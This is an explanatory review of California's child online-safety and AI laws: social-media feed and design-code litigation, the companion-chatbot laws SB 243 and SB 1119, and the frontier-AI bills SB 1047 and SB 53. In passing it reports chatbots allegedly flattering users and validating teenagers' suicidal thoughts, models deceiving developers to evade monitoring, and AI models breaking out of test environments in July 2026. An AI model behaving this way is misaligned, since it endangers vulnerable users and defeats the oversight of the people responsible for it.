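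NetChoice sued that November. Edward Davila, another trial judge in San Jose, blocked two provisions on 31 December 2024 and let the rest stand, although the courts paused the whole law during the appeal. The Ninth Circuit ruled on 9 September 2025. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* (2025) goes through the decision provision by provision. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, is an advocacy group that supported the state in the case. The results after both rulings were:

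| Provision of SB 976 | Reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No personalized feeds without a parent's consent | NetChoice did not show how its members' feeds work or which of them are expressive | Not blocked |
| Minors' accounts private by default | Neutral as to content; passes intermediate scrutiny | Not blocked |
| Age checks from 2027 | Too early to judge, because the state had not written the rules | Not blocked |
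| Like counts hidden by default | Based on content; fails strict scrutiny | Blocked by the appeals court |
| No notifications at night or during school hours without a parent's consent | Probably violates the First Amendment | Blocked by the trial court |
| Companies must publish how many minors use the service | Probably violates the First Amendment | Blocked by the trial court |

SB 976 did better in court than the design code mainly because it does not require anyone to evaluate content. A platform can tell whether a feed uses a child's viewing history without judging the videos. Where SB 976 did regulate particular information, as with like counts, it failed for a reason similar to the one that defeated the design code's impact assessments. Its definition of a feed is also much more precise than the design code's phrase "materially detrimental", and the court rejected NetChoice's claim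 that the law was vague.

Procedure also helped the state. The judges held that NetChoice had not produced the evidence that *Moody* requires, and they did not hold that California may restrict feeds. According to Mondaq's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Davila had already ruled that NetChoice could not challenge the feed restrictions as applied to its members, because each member's algorithm works differently and each company would have to take part.

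Meta, Google and TikTok therefore sued separately in November 2025, which forced the courts to consider the feeds themselves. Meta said the law would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable" to minors, according to MediaPost's *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations* (2026). Davila refused to block the law on 5 August 2026. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* explains that he thought a feed based on a user's own behavior reflects that person's interests and does not express the platform's views. He did not see the feeds as an expression of the platform's community guidelines, which contain the standards that *Moody* protected.

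Davila's distinction can be challenged. Platforms combine what they know about a user with their own decisions about what to promote or demote, so a feed may reflect both. He focused on the algorithms' main function and paid less attention to the many steps involved. On 21 August he again refused to suspend the law during the companies' appeal.

### AB 2246, the new design code

Newsom signed 13 child-safety bills on 10 September 2026, according to MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). They included limits on chatbots and two laws that respond directly to the court rulings. AB 2246 repeals the 2022 design code and replaces it from 1 January 2027. Assemblymember Buffy Wicks wrote both laws.

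The new code keeps the six signs that children are likely to use a service, the duty to estimate ages or protect everyone, and the high default privacy settings, but it drops the impact assessments. The other provisions that the courts blocked were rewritten twice, as shown by the committee's analysis of the April draft and by the final text on the website of the nonprofit news organization CalMatters (2026).

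| 2022 code | April 2026 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| No use of data that is "materially detrimental" to a child | No use that would cause an "average child" significant mental suffering or discrimination | Reasonable steps to prevent listed harms |
| Profiling by default only with safeguards, and only if necessary for the service or in children's best interests | No profiling by default | Profiling by default only with safeguards, and only if necessary for the service or for a child's safety, privacy or education |
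| No new uses of a child's data unless in children's best interests | No new uses | No new uses, except for purposes such as security, measurement and system improvement |
| No dark patterns that obtain unnecessary data, weaken privacy or harm a child | No dark patterns that obtain unnecessary data or weaken privacy | Same as the April draft |

Business groups influenced these changes. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations told the committee that "mental suffering" was still too vague. They also said platforms profile young users partly to keep harmful posts away from them, so a complete ban on profiling could expose teenagers to more of those posts. The final law addresses both objections, though probably not to the groups' full satisfaction.

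The listed harms include foreseeable physical or financial harm, serious intrusions on privacy and illegal discrimination. Psychological harm counts only if it is severe and would be foreseeable for "a reasonable child", which addresses the Ninth Circuit's concern about a single unusually sensitive user. Companies can still argue that this standard is vague because it does not say how much distress is severe. The law also states that companies have no duty to monitor or remove other people's posts, or to rank content in a particular way.

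Other changes address problems that came up in the litigation. The old code had no severability clause, which tells courts to keep the rest of a law if they strike down part of it. Its 90-day grace period led to years of argument over whether the rest of the code could survive if that provision fell. The new code adds the clause and drops the grace period. Penalties double to $5,000 per affected child for negligent violations and $15,000 for intentional ones, and public prosecutors other than the Attorney General can now sue. A child can also cancel a contract, including terms of service, that resulted from a design feature of the service. Repealing the old code may make much of NetChoice's existing lawsuit moot, but the association could bring similar claims against the new text.

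### AB 1709, feeds and autoplay for under-16s

AB 1709 began as a ban on social media accounts for anyone under 16. EPIC (2026) told senators in June that courts would probably strike down such a ban and that the precedent could damage other child-safety laws. The Legislature changed the bill so that under-16s can keep their accounts if the platform does not give them an "addictive feature". It passed the Senate 39–0, and the Assembly approved the amended version 78–0.

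The final text (GovBuddy, *AB 1709*, 2026) covers personalized feeds and autoplay, and lets the Attorney General add other features by regulation. Its definition of a feed closely follows SB 976. Children can still search, exchange private messages and see posts from people they have chosen to follow. The law exempts cloud storage services and sites that only handle sales or product reviews. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

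It is stricter than SB 976 because a parent cannot consent to a personalized feed for a child under 16. SB 976 will still let parents consent for 16- and 17-year-olds. The penalties are also much higher, at up to $25,000 per affected minor for negligence and $50,000 for a knowing violation. A platform that negligently showed personalized feeds to 10,000 children under 16 could owe $250 million, compared with $25 million under the 2022 code for a negligent violation affecting as many children.

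The law relies on a separate statute, the Digital Age Assurance Act, to determine who is under 16. The person who sets up a phone or computer enters the user's age, and the operating system passes an age range to apps that request it. This requires little new data and no identity documents, so it should be easier to defend than the Texas system, but it is easier to evade because the ages are self-reported. Operating system companies have until July 2027 to collect ages for devices set up before the act took effect, according to the law firm Orrick. When an app cannot get an age this way, it must use the method required by SB 976, for which Bonta proposed regulations in May 2026.

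Meta, Google and TikTok filed separate suits against AB 1709 on 4 November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children* (2026). They asked federal courts to block the law before January, arguing that it violates the First Amendment and Section 230. TikTok objected especially to the loss of parental choice. It described a mother who has linked her account to her 15-year-old's, set a 30-minute daily limit and decided that a personalized feed is suitable, a decision the law would override.

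### What each side takes from the rulings

Dinzeo (2026), in *California passes slate of bills advancing child online-safety push*, reported that legislators drew on years of litigation when they wrote the 2026 bills. The main lesson is to regulate what a service does with a child's data without regulating content on its merits. Legislators have also learned to judge harm by its effect on a typical child, to avoid making age checks a condition of access, and to draft laws so that the rest survives if a court strikes down one clause. A broad law is harder to defeat in a facial challenge, since *Moody* requires the challenger to account for all its applications. This advantage disappears when a large company challenges how the law applies to its own product.

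NetChoice and its members argue that these laws restrict speech however legislators word them. They compare choosing what to recommend to an editor's work, and say that disliking the effect on young readers does not entitle California to take over that work. Minors also have First Amendment rights, and in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that AB 1709 covers features so basic to social media that the law would amount to a ban for teenagers, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California's new teen social media law challenged in court* (2026).

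The state answers that it is regulating a product feature that encourages compulsive use. AB 1709's legislative findings cite companies' internal documents, including some that compared their products to slot machines. Bonta argued in the SB 976 case that protecting children's health is a paramount interest. Recent cases brought under other laws support the claim that the products can cause harm. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a woman who said that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child. In August Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states and to set a default two-hour daily limit for teenagers. But for a restriction to be constitutional, the state would also have to show that it is tailored to the harm, and the ban on feeds, which has no parental exception, will be harder to justify than SB 976.

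The findings in AB 1709 still defend "a minimum age requirement for social media use", although the final law has none. The companies could cite this passage as evidence that the state's real aim is to keep children off their platforms.

The companies' free-speech and Section 230 arguments are in some tension. If a feed is the platform's speech, the First Amendment is more likely to protect it, but Section 230 may not, because it covers content that others provide. If the feed merely passes on users' posts, the reverse is true. Davila's description of feeds as a mirror weakens the companies' free-speech claim but could strengthen their Section 230 claim. The Ninth Circuit will probably hear the SB 976 appeal in spring 2027. AB 1709 will have taken effect by then unless a court blocks it.

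## 2023 to 2026: child safety law reaches AI chatbots

A chatbot produces its own text, whereas a social media feed selects posts that other people wrote. A chatbot can also keep a conversation with a child going for hours. California passed two chatbot laws, SB 243 in 2025 and SB 1119 in 2026, after several families blamed chatbots for the suicides of their teenage children.

Both laws apply to companion chatbots, AI systems that hold human-like conversations and can keep up a social relationship with a user. The definition covers apps that offer artificial friends or partners, such as Replika and Character.AI, and can also cover general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. It excludes customer service bots, workplace tools and video game characters.

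### The deaths and the lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming a romantic attachment to a character on Character.AI. His mother sued the company in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025. His parents allege in *Raine v. OpenAI* that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts for months, discouraged him from seeking his family's help and gave him advice on methods. *SB 1119* (2026), a bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists other cases, the earliest involving a 13-year-old Character.AI user in Colorado who died in November 2023.

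The committee's staff traced part of the problem to how companies train chatbots. Developers adjust a model using people's feedback on its answers, which can teach the model to agree with and flatter users, a tendency known as sycophancy. Stanford researchers the staff cited found that AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49 percent more often than human answers did. People who received such answers also trusted the systems more and wanted to keep using them, which gives companies a commercial reason to leave the flaw in place. The research does not show how often chatbots contribute to suicide, and the accounts in the lawsuits are allegations.

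Some companies changed their products after the suits. Character.AI said in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18, and OpenAI said it would let parents link their accounts to their teenagers' and receive alerts about acute distress. In December 2025 attorneys general from 42 states asked the main chatbot companies for more safeguards, including independent audits.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that ChatGPT tells children how to harm themselves, according to CBN's *After Teen's Death, California Passes 'Adam's Law' to Regulate AI Chatbots*. Eight more states sued on 14 October, alleging that OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says its protections for young users lead the industry.

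### Whether a chatbot's words are protected speech

Character.AI argued in *Garcia* that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. In May 2025 a judge in Florida rejected that defense and let the case proceed on the theory that the chatbot was a defective product. The parties later settled, so no appeals court will rule on the question in this case.

Other suits have not settled the First Amendment question either. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes an April 2026 ruling that let a case against OpenAI continue, but that dispute was about an overlapping case in state court. *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (Capriel, 2026) covers a federal case over a mass shooting at Florida State University. That October, the plaintiff, the widow of a victim, argued that OpenAI could not use the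 First Amendment as a shield.

The Assembly committee's staff argued that the state can regulate AI output without violating the First Amendment, because the amendment protects human expression and nobody at the company chooses the text a language model generates. They relied on Justice Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, which suggested that protection weakens as technology loosens the link between an output and a human decision. They also quoted the law professor Cass Sunstein, who wrote that a government restricting the speech of Frankenstein's monster probably does not violate Dr. Frankenstein's rights.

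But Sunstein also accepts that restricting an AI system's speech might violate the rights of people, including its users. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, by the free-speech advocacy group FIRE, develops the argument from a Ninth Circuit case, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*. Two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide containing errors, and the court refused to hold the publisher liable because the threat of such suits would discourage people from publishing useful information. FIRE expects chatbot companies facing similar liability to stop their models from answering practical questions. It cites a tracker listing nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers.

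FIRE also notes that one system can be both a search engine and a companion, and that the First Amendment may treat those functions differently. California's rules against simulated romance with a child are therefore probably easier to defend than rules on what a chatbot may tell a child about health.

### SB 243 and the veto of AB 1064

Newsom signed SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, on 13 October 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and TechInformed's *California passes SB 243, first child safety rules for AI chatbots* described California as the first state to regulate companion chatbots, although New York had already passed guardrails on suicide and self-harm. The main provisions of SB 243 were:

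- All users: an operator must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled. It must also have a published protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, which includes referring them to crisis services.
- Known minors: the operator had to disclose that the chatbot was AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.
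- Reports: from July 2027 operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.
- Lawsuits: an injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The rules for minors applied only if the operator knew that a user was a minor, so a company that never asked users' ages had few obligations under them. Early versions of the bill required outside audits, but the Legislature removed that requirement after the industry objected.

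AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was much stricter. It barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of, among other things, encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, engaging in sexual conversation, offering unsupervised therapy, or putting a child's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy or safety.

The standard was hard to meet because it depended on what a chatbot could do, no matter how careful its maker had been. Industry groups quoted in the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) gave the example of healthy eating tips, which would help most users but might encourage a user's eating disorder. The model would have no information about the disorder unless the user mentioned it. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reported critics' objection that companies and regulators would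 have to decide what is factual. NetChoice's *One Big Beautiful Veto Request Letter* (2025) predicted that companies would withdraw products made for children, including educational ones, and that children would keep using products designed for adults.

Newsom vetoed the bill. He wrote that its restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products, and that teenagers need to learn how to use AI safely. He promised to work with legislators on a new bill in 2026 that would build on SB 243.

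### The rival ballot measures

Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, proposed a ballot initiative for November 2026, as Alastair Mactaggart had done earlier with privacy. The initiative included new bans on the AI systems children could use. In December 2025 OpenAI proposed a competing measure that largely repeated SB 243. Under both measures, the one with more votes would prevail, and critics accused OpenAI of trying to block stronger rules.

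OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals in January 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026). The joint measure required companies to estimate users' ages, submit to independent audits and prevent chatbots from simulating romance with children. It dropped Common Sense Media's proposed ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexual conversation, and a ban on smartphones in schools.

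Padilla called the merger a breakthrough but wanted the Legislature to handle the subject. The measure would have amended the state constitution, making later changes difficult, which is a serious drawback for a technology that changes every few months. In March, a coalition of child-safety and civil society groups published an open letter against letting OpenAI write its own rules. Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted the campaign, and legislators used its framework in SB 1119.

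### How SB 1119 changed before it passed

Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks wrote SB 1119, also called Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI, which had campaigned against state AI laws a year earlier, negotiated over the text and then endorsed it. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also took part. The Senate gave final approval by 39 votes to 0 on 31 August 2026, and Newsom signed the bill on 10 September.

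The committee's July analysis and the final text, which is available in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), show how much the bill changed over the summer:

| Subject | June 2026 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year, under rules written by the Attorney General | Every two years, with the first due by January 2029 or before the operator's first launch, whichever is later |
| Small companies | No exemption from audits | Operators with revenue under $500 million exempt from audits until 2032 |
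| Flattery | No "excessively sycophantic" responses | Reasonable measures against excessive praise that is disproportionate to the context |
| Risk to a child | Notify a linked parent within 12 hours | For an imminent threat of self-harm, notify a linked parent as soon as practicable or connect the child to a crisis line |
| Damages in private suits | Actual and punitive | Actual only |

Most of these changes made the law cheaper to comply with, but the rule on push notifications became stricter. The draft restricted them at certain hours, while the final law requires them to be off for children unless a parent allows them.

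### What an operator must do before launch

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue plans to release its first companion chatbot in March 2029 and wants to admit teenagers. The chatbot helps with homework, remembers past conversations and talks to users about their day. Under SB 1119, the company has to complete five tasks first.

1. Age assurance. The company must determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. It would determine ages in the way AB 1709 requires of social media platforms, normally from the age range that the user's device sends.

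2. Risk assessment. It must evaluate the chatbot for four kinds of harm, which closely match those listed in AB 2246, the new design code. The written assessment must cite the public benchmarks and research that the company consulted. If it used only public benchmarks, it must explain why. If the tests showed, for example, that the chatbot discourages lonely users from talking to their friends in long conversations, the company would have to take reasonable steps to reduce the risk and document them.

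3. Protections for children. These include a crisis protocol, parental controls, regular reminders that the chatbot is AI, and a way for outsiders to report incidents to the company. The company must also take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of behavior, such as encouraging self-harm, claiming to have emotions, expressing romantic interest, and urging a child to hide their use from parents.

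4. Publication. The company must post a child safety policy that explains in general terms how it prevents harm, identifies children and responds to crises.

5. Outside audit. An independent auditor must examine the company's policies and controls, and the report must describe any material departures from the law. The company sends a summary to the Attorney General within 30 business days of receiving the report and posts a shorter one online within 90 days. The Attorney General can demand the full report only for cause and must keep it confidential.

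SB 1119 does not let the auditor or the state block a launch, but a company that released a chatbot despite a bad audit would create evidence against itself. AB 1405 sets standards for auditors and creates a state registry of them. Newsom signed it together with SB 813, the law on independent verification organizations, according to CIO Dive.

If the company launched in October 2027, its audit would come later, because existing operators have until January 2029. With $50 million in revenue, it would need no audit before 2032. In either case, it would still have to do the other four tasks.

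A company that bars children must still determine users' ages or apply the children's protections to everyone, and publish an explanation of how it does so, but the other duties do not apply to it. Forlini reported that Anthropic, which does not allow users under 18, negotiated its way out of the law, but the final text still applies the age and publication duties to adult-only services.

### What happens while a child uses the chatbot

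By default, a child's account carries no memory between conversations, sends no push notifications, and limits use to one hour in a continuous session and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. The memory rule is looser for users aged 16 and 17 if the operator has effective safeguards. Parents can also block the chatbot for a child under 16. The daily limit covers all of one operator's chatbots, so a teenager could still spend two hours a day with each of three companies' products.

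If a child expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must offer a clear referral to a crisis service. When the operator finds a credible and imminent threat, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. The operator can choose either option, although news coverage often described the parental alert as mandatory. If the operator learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

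A company that substantially modifies its product must do a new risk assessment. If the assessment shows a higher risk to children, the company needs a new audit before releasing the modified version.

Public prosecutors can seek the same penalties as under AB 2246. If the company in the example negligently left the two-hour limit off for 10,000 children, it could owe $5,000 per child, or $50 million. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, can sue over failures in the crisis protocol, default settings, AI notices and other safeguards. Financial losses must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. Children cannot sue merely because a company skipped its risk assessment or audit.

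This right to sue is narrower in one respect than the one in SB 243, which guaranteed at least $1,000 per violation. SB 1119 repeals SB 243's special duties toward known minors, so the $1,000 minimum no longer applies to them.

The repeal also appears to create a six-month gap. It has no delayed start date, so it takes effect on 1 January 2027, along with the duty to determine users' ages, but most of the new protections begin on 1 July. Between those dates, operators would have no statutory duty under either law to remind children to take breaks or to prevent sexually explicit material. The suicide protocol for all users remains in force.

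### What is new compared with the online safety laws

SB 1119 applies to one type of product and revives the duty to assess risks before release that the Ninth Circuit blocked in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. It also requires independent child safety audits, and Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* describes it as the first law in the country to do so. The new audits examine how the product treats a child, while the cybersecurity audits California already required under its privacy rules protect personal data.

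The new assessment may have a better chance in court than the one in the 2022 design code. Under SB 1119, a company tests its own product for four defined harms rather than judging material written by others, and it does not have to send the assessment itself to the state. But the company must still decide what counts as severe emotional harm and publish a description of how it prevents that harm, which a court could regard as compelled speech on a contested subject.

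### Objections on privacy, access and vagueness

Age assurance affects adults as well as children. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that operators must determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone. The second option avoids collecting ages, but it would limit adults to two hours a day until the company actually knew they were adults. Most companies will probably prefer to check ages. The state replies that a device's age signal does not identify the user.

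The crisis rules raise a different privacy problem, because a company can detect an imminent threat only by analyzing what children write. Teenagers may say less if they fear that a parent will be told. The law tries to limit this risk by requiring the company to warn the child that it is notifying a parent, and by ruling out parental notice where it would put the child at risk of serious harm. It also bars companies from selling information from children's conversations or using it to target advertising at them. Supporters wanted these limits because users tell companion chatbots intimate details about their lives.

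The trade association TechNet argued that a fixed limit makes little sense for a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork. SB 1119 addresses Newsom's objection to AB 1064 by letting minors use chatbots and letting parents lift the limits. OpenAI said the law combines strong protections with "continued access to useful AI tools" (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). This does not help teenagers whose parents are unwilling or unable to link an account. Barring minors is also the cheapest way to comply, so the law could still cause some companies to exclude them, which Newsom said he wanted to avoid.

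Business groups said the standard of severe psychological harm to "a reasonable child" was nearly impossible to apply because children differ so much in age and resilience. They also said a ban on attempts to "diagnose or treat" a child could cover ordinary, well-meant conversation. Staff replied that the bill mostly concerns narrow and abhorrent content that a human adult could often be held liable for saying to a child. This reply is convincing for sexual conversation or encouragement of suicide, but much less so for flattery, because adults can lawfully flatter children.

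The final text addresses part of the complaint. It replaces the term "sycophantic" with a description of the conduct, allows age-appropriate information about abuse and bullying, and requires reasonable measures rather than a guarantee. A company that tested its chatbot and corrected the problems it found would have a defense if the chatbot later produced a forbidden sentence. AB 1064 would not have clearly provided that defense. Companies still have to guess how much praise is disproportionate, and a court that treats chatbot output as speech would demand more precision from the law than one that treats it as a product.

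## 2024 and 2025: the vetoed safety bill and the transparency law that replaced it

Companion chatbots mostly endanger the people who talk to them, but the most capable AI models raise the worry that someone could use one to build a weapon or attack a power grid and harm people who have never used AI. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote two bills about this risk. SB 1047 would have let the state sue a company that released an unreasonably dangerous model, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires the largest companies to publish a safety plan and follow it, but lets them decide what the plan says.

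### SB 1047 as the Legislature passed it

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate passed it by 30 to 9 the next day. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations costing over $100 million, and versions of those models retrained with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing over $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds by regulation, but not the minimum costs.

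The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer had duties at each stage:

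- Before training: it had to protect the model against theft, write a safety and security protocol, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". That meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control.
- Before release: it had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and add safeguards. It could not release the model, or use it internally for anything except training and testing, if an unreasonable risk remained.
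- Every year: from 2026 it had to hire an outside auditor and publish a redacted version of the audit report. A senior executive also had to sign a statement of compliance for the Attorney General.
- After an incident: it had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General. Reportable incidents included the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. They also included a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this made a critical harm more likely.

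The vetoed bill would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down those customers' work.

The bill's central duty was for developers to take "reasonable care", a standard courts already use in negligence cases, to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill required courts to consider how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar companies, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. No single factor was decisive, so a company could follow its own protocol and still be found liable.

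Under the vetoed bill, the Attorney General could have sought penalties for violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty depended on the cost of the computing power used to train the model. It was 10 percent of that cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $20 million and $60 million for a model trained with $200 million of computing power. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, including punitive damages, and a court order to stop the conduct. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the regulations.

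### Supporters, opponents and the veto

Wiener argued that the bill dealt with crimes people already wanted to commit and that AI could make easier. He told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that people were already trying to shut down electric grids and build chemical weapons. The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who did most to develop modern AI, also supported it. Supporters thought a catastrophe would do too much harm for lawmakers to wait for one as the first evidence of danger.

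The bill met strong resistance in Silicon Valley, including from OpenAI (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Large technology companies said it would chill the AI economy, and some warned that companies would leave the state. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected to a law based on size, because a small company could also build a dangerous model. Eight of California's members of Congress intervened against the bill, a move that Pho (2026) called unusual in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

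Anyone can download and modify the weights of an open model, and SB 1047 would have made the original developer responsible for many of the modified copies. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that this would punish developers for other people's misuse and discourage the open release of models that universities and small companies depend on. Supporters could reply that the bill required only reasonable care, and that the shutdown duty did not extend to copies outside the developer's control. But a developer cannot take back weights it has published, so it would have had to predict before release what strangers might do with them. The bill would therefore have burdened open models much more than models that a company keeps on its own servers.

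In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons for rejecting the bill. He thought a law that covered only the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not people used it in a risky setting or with sensitive data.

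Although Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he rejected the arguments that there was no problem to solve and that California had no business regulating risks to national security. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, but that it had to rest on evidence and science. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world.

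Newsom's objection to size thresholds did not carry over into SB 53, which uses the same figure of 10^26 operations as the vetoed bill. SB 53 also adds a revenue test, so it covers fewer models than a law based on computing alone. His demand for evidence had more influence on what followed.

### The 2025 expert report and "trust but verify"

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Li led it with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computing dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The group published its final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025.

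Policymakers faced what researchers call an evidence dilemma. If a state regulates early, it may lock in rules that do not work, and if it waits for proof, it may act too late. The group's answer was "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie report on putting the principle into practice, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices because they have most of the technical expertise. The state also makes them disclose the evidence behind those practices and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. The evidence can later inform stricter or looser rules.

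The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators from that September, quotes the recommendations that shaped the new bill:

- Policymakers should ask what risk a model adds beyond existing tools such as search engines.
- Companies should disclose what they know. The group compared AI developers to tobacco companies, which hid their own research on smoking and lung cancer.
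- Developers should have to report incidents, and users should be able to.
- Legal protection for whistleblowers could extend to employees who report a danger even if nobody has broken a law.
- Policymakers should be cautious about thresholds based on the size of a company, because a small one, such as China's DeepSeek, can build an influential and risky model.

The group also emphasized independent evaluation of companies' safety practices. Legislators adopted much of the disclosure advice but dropped outside audits and ignored the warning about company size.

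### What SB 53 requires

Wiener rewrote a pending bill, SB 53, to put the report into law. The Senate gave the bill final approval on 13 September 2025 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

The law has two tiers. Any company that has trained or begun training a frontier model is a frontier developer and has a few basic duties. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, those above the $500 million revenue threshold.

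Nearly everything in the law depends on its definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The law excludes risks from information that is already public in similar form and from lawful activity of the federal government, and it does not count falls in share prices as damage.

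A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework". It describes how the company handles ten subjects, including:

- the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, and how the company tests for them;
- the safeguards it applies when a model has those capabilities;
- its use of outside evaluators;
- its protection of unreleased model weights from theft;
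- the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model evades oversight.

The law sets no minimum standard for any of these. A company could write that it rarely uses outside evaluators and still comply. But once a company has published its framework, it must follow it, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

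Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. For smaller developers, the report is little more than a product description, with the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and any role outsiders played in them. It can include all this in the "system card" that AI companies usually publish with a new model. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

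Some of the most serious risks arise before release, when a company's own staff use a model. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These confidential summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule.

Developers of both sizes must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

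- theft of or tampering with model weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model that deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Most items on this list are events in which someone has already been hurt, so the law did not cover the July 2026 attacks, in which AI models broke out of their test environments and into other organizations' systems.

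The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer cannot punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. An employee who sues need only show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

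The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty covers missing documents, unreported incidents, false statements and a company's failure to follow its own framework. It applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that ignores its reporting duties faces no fine under the act.

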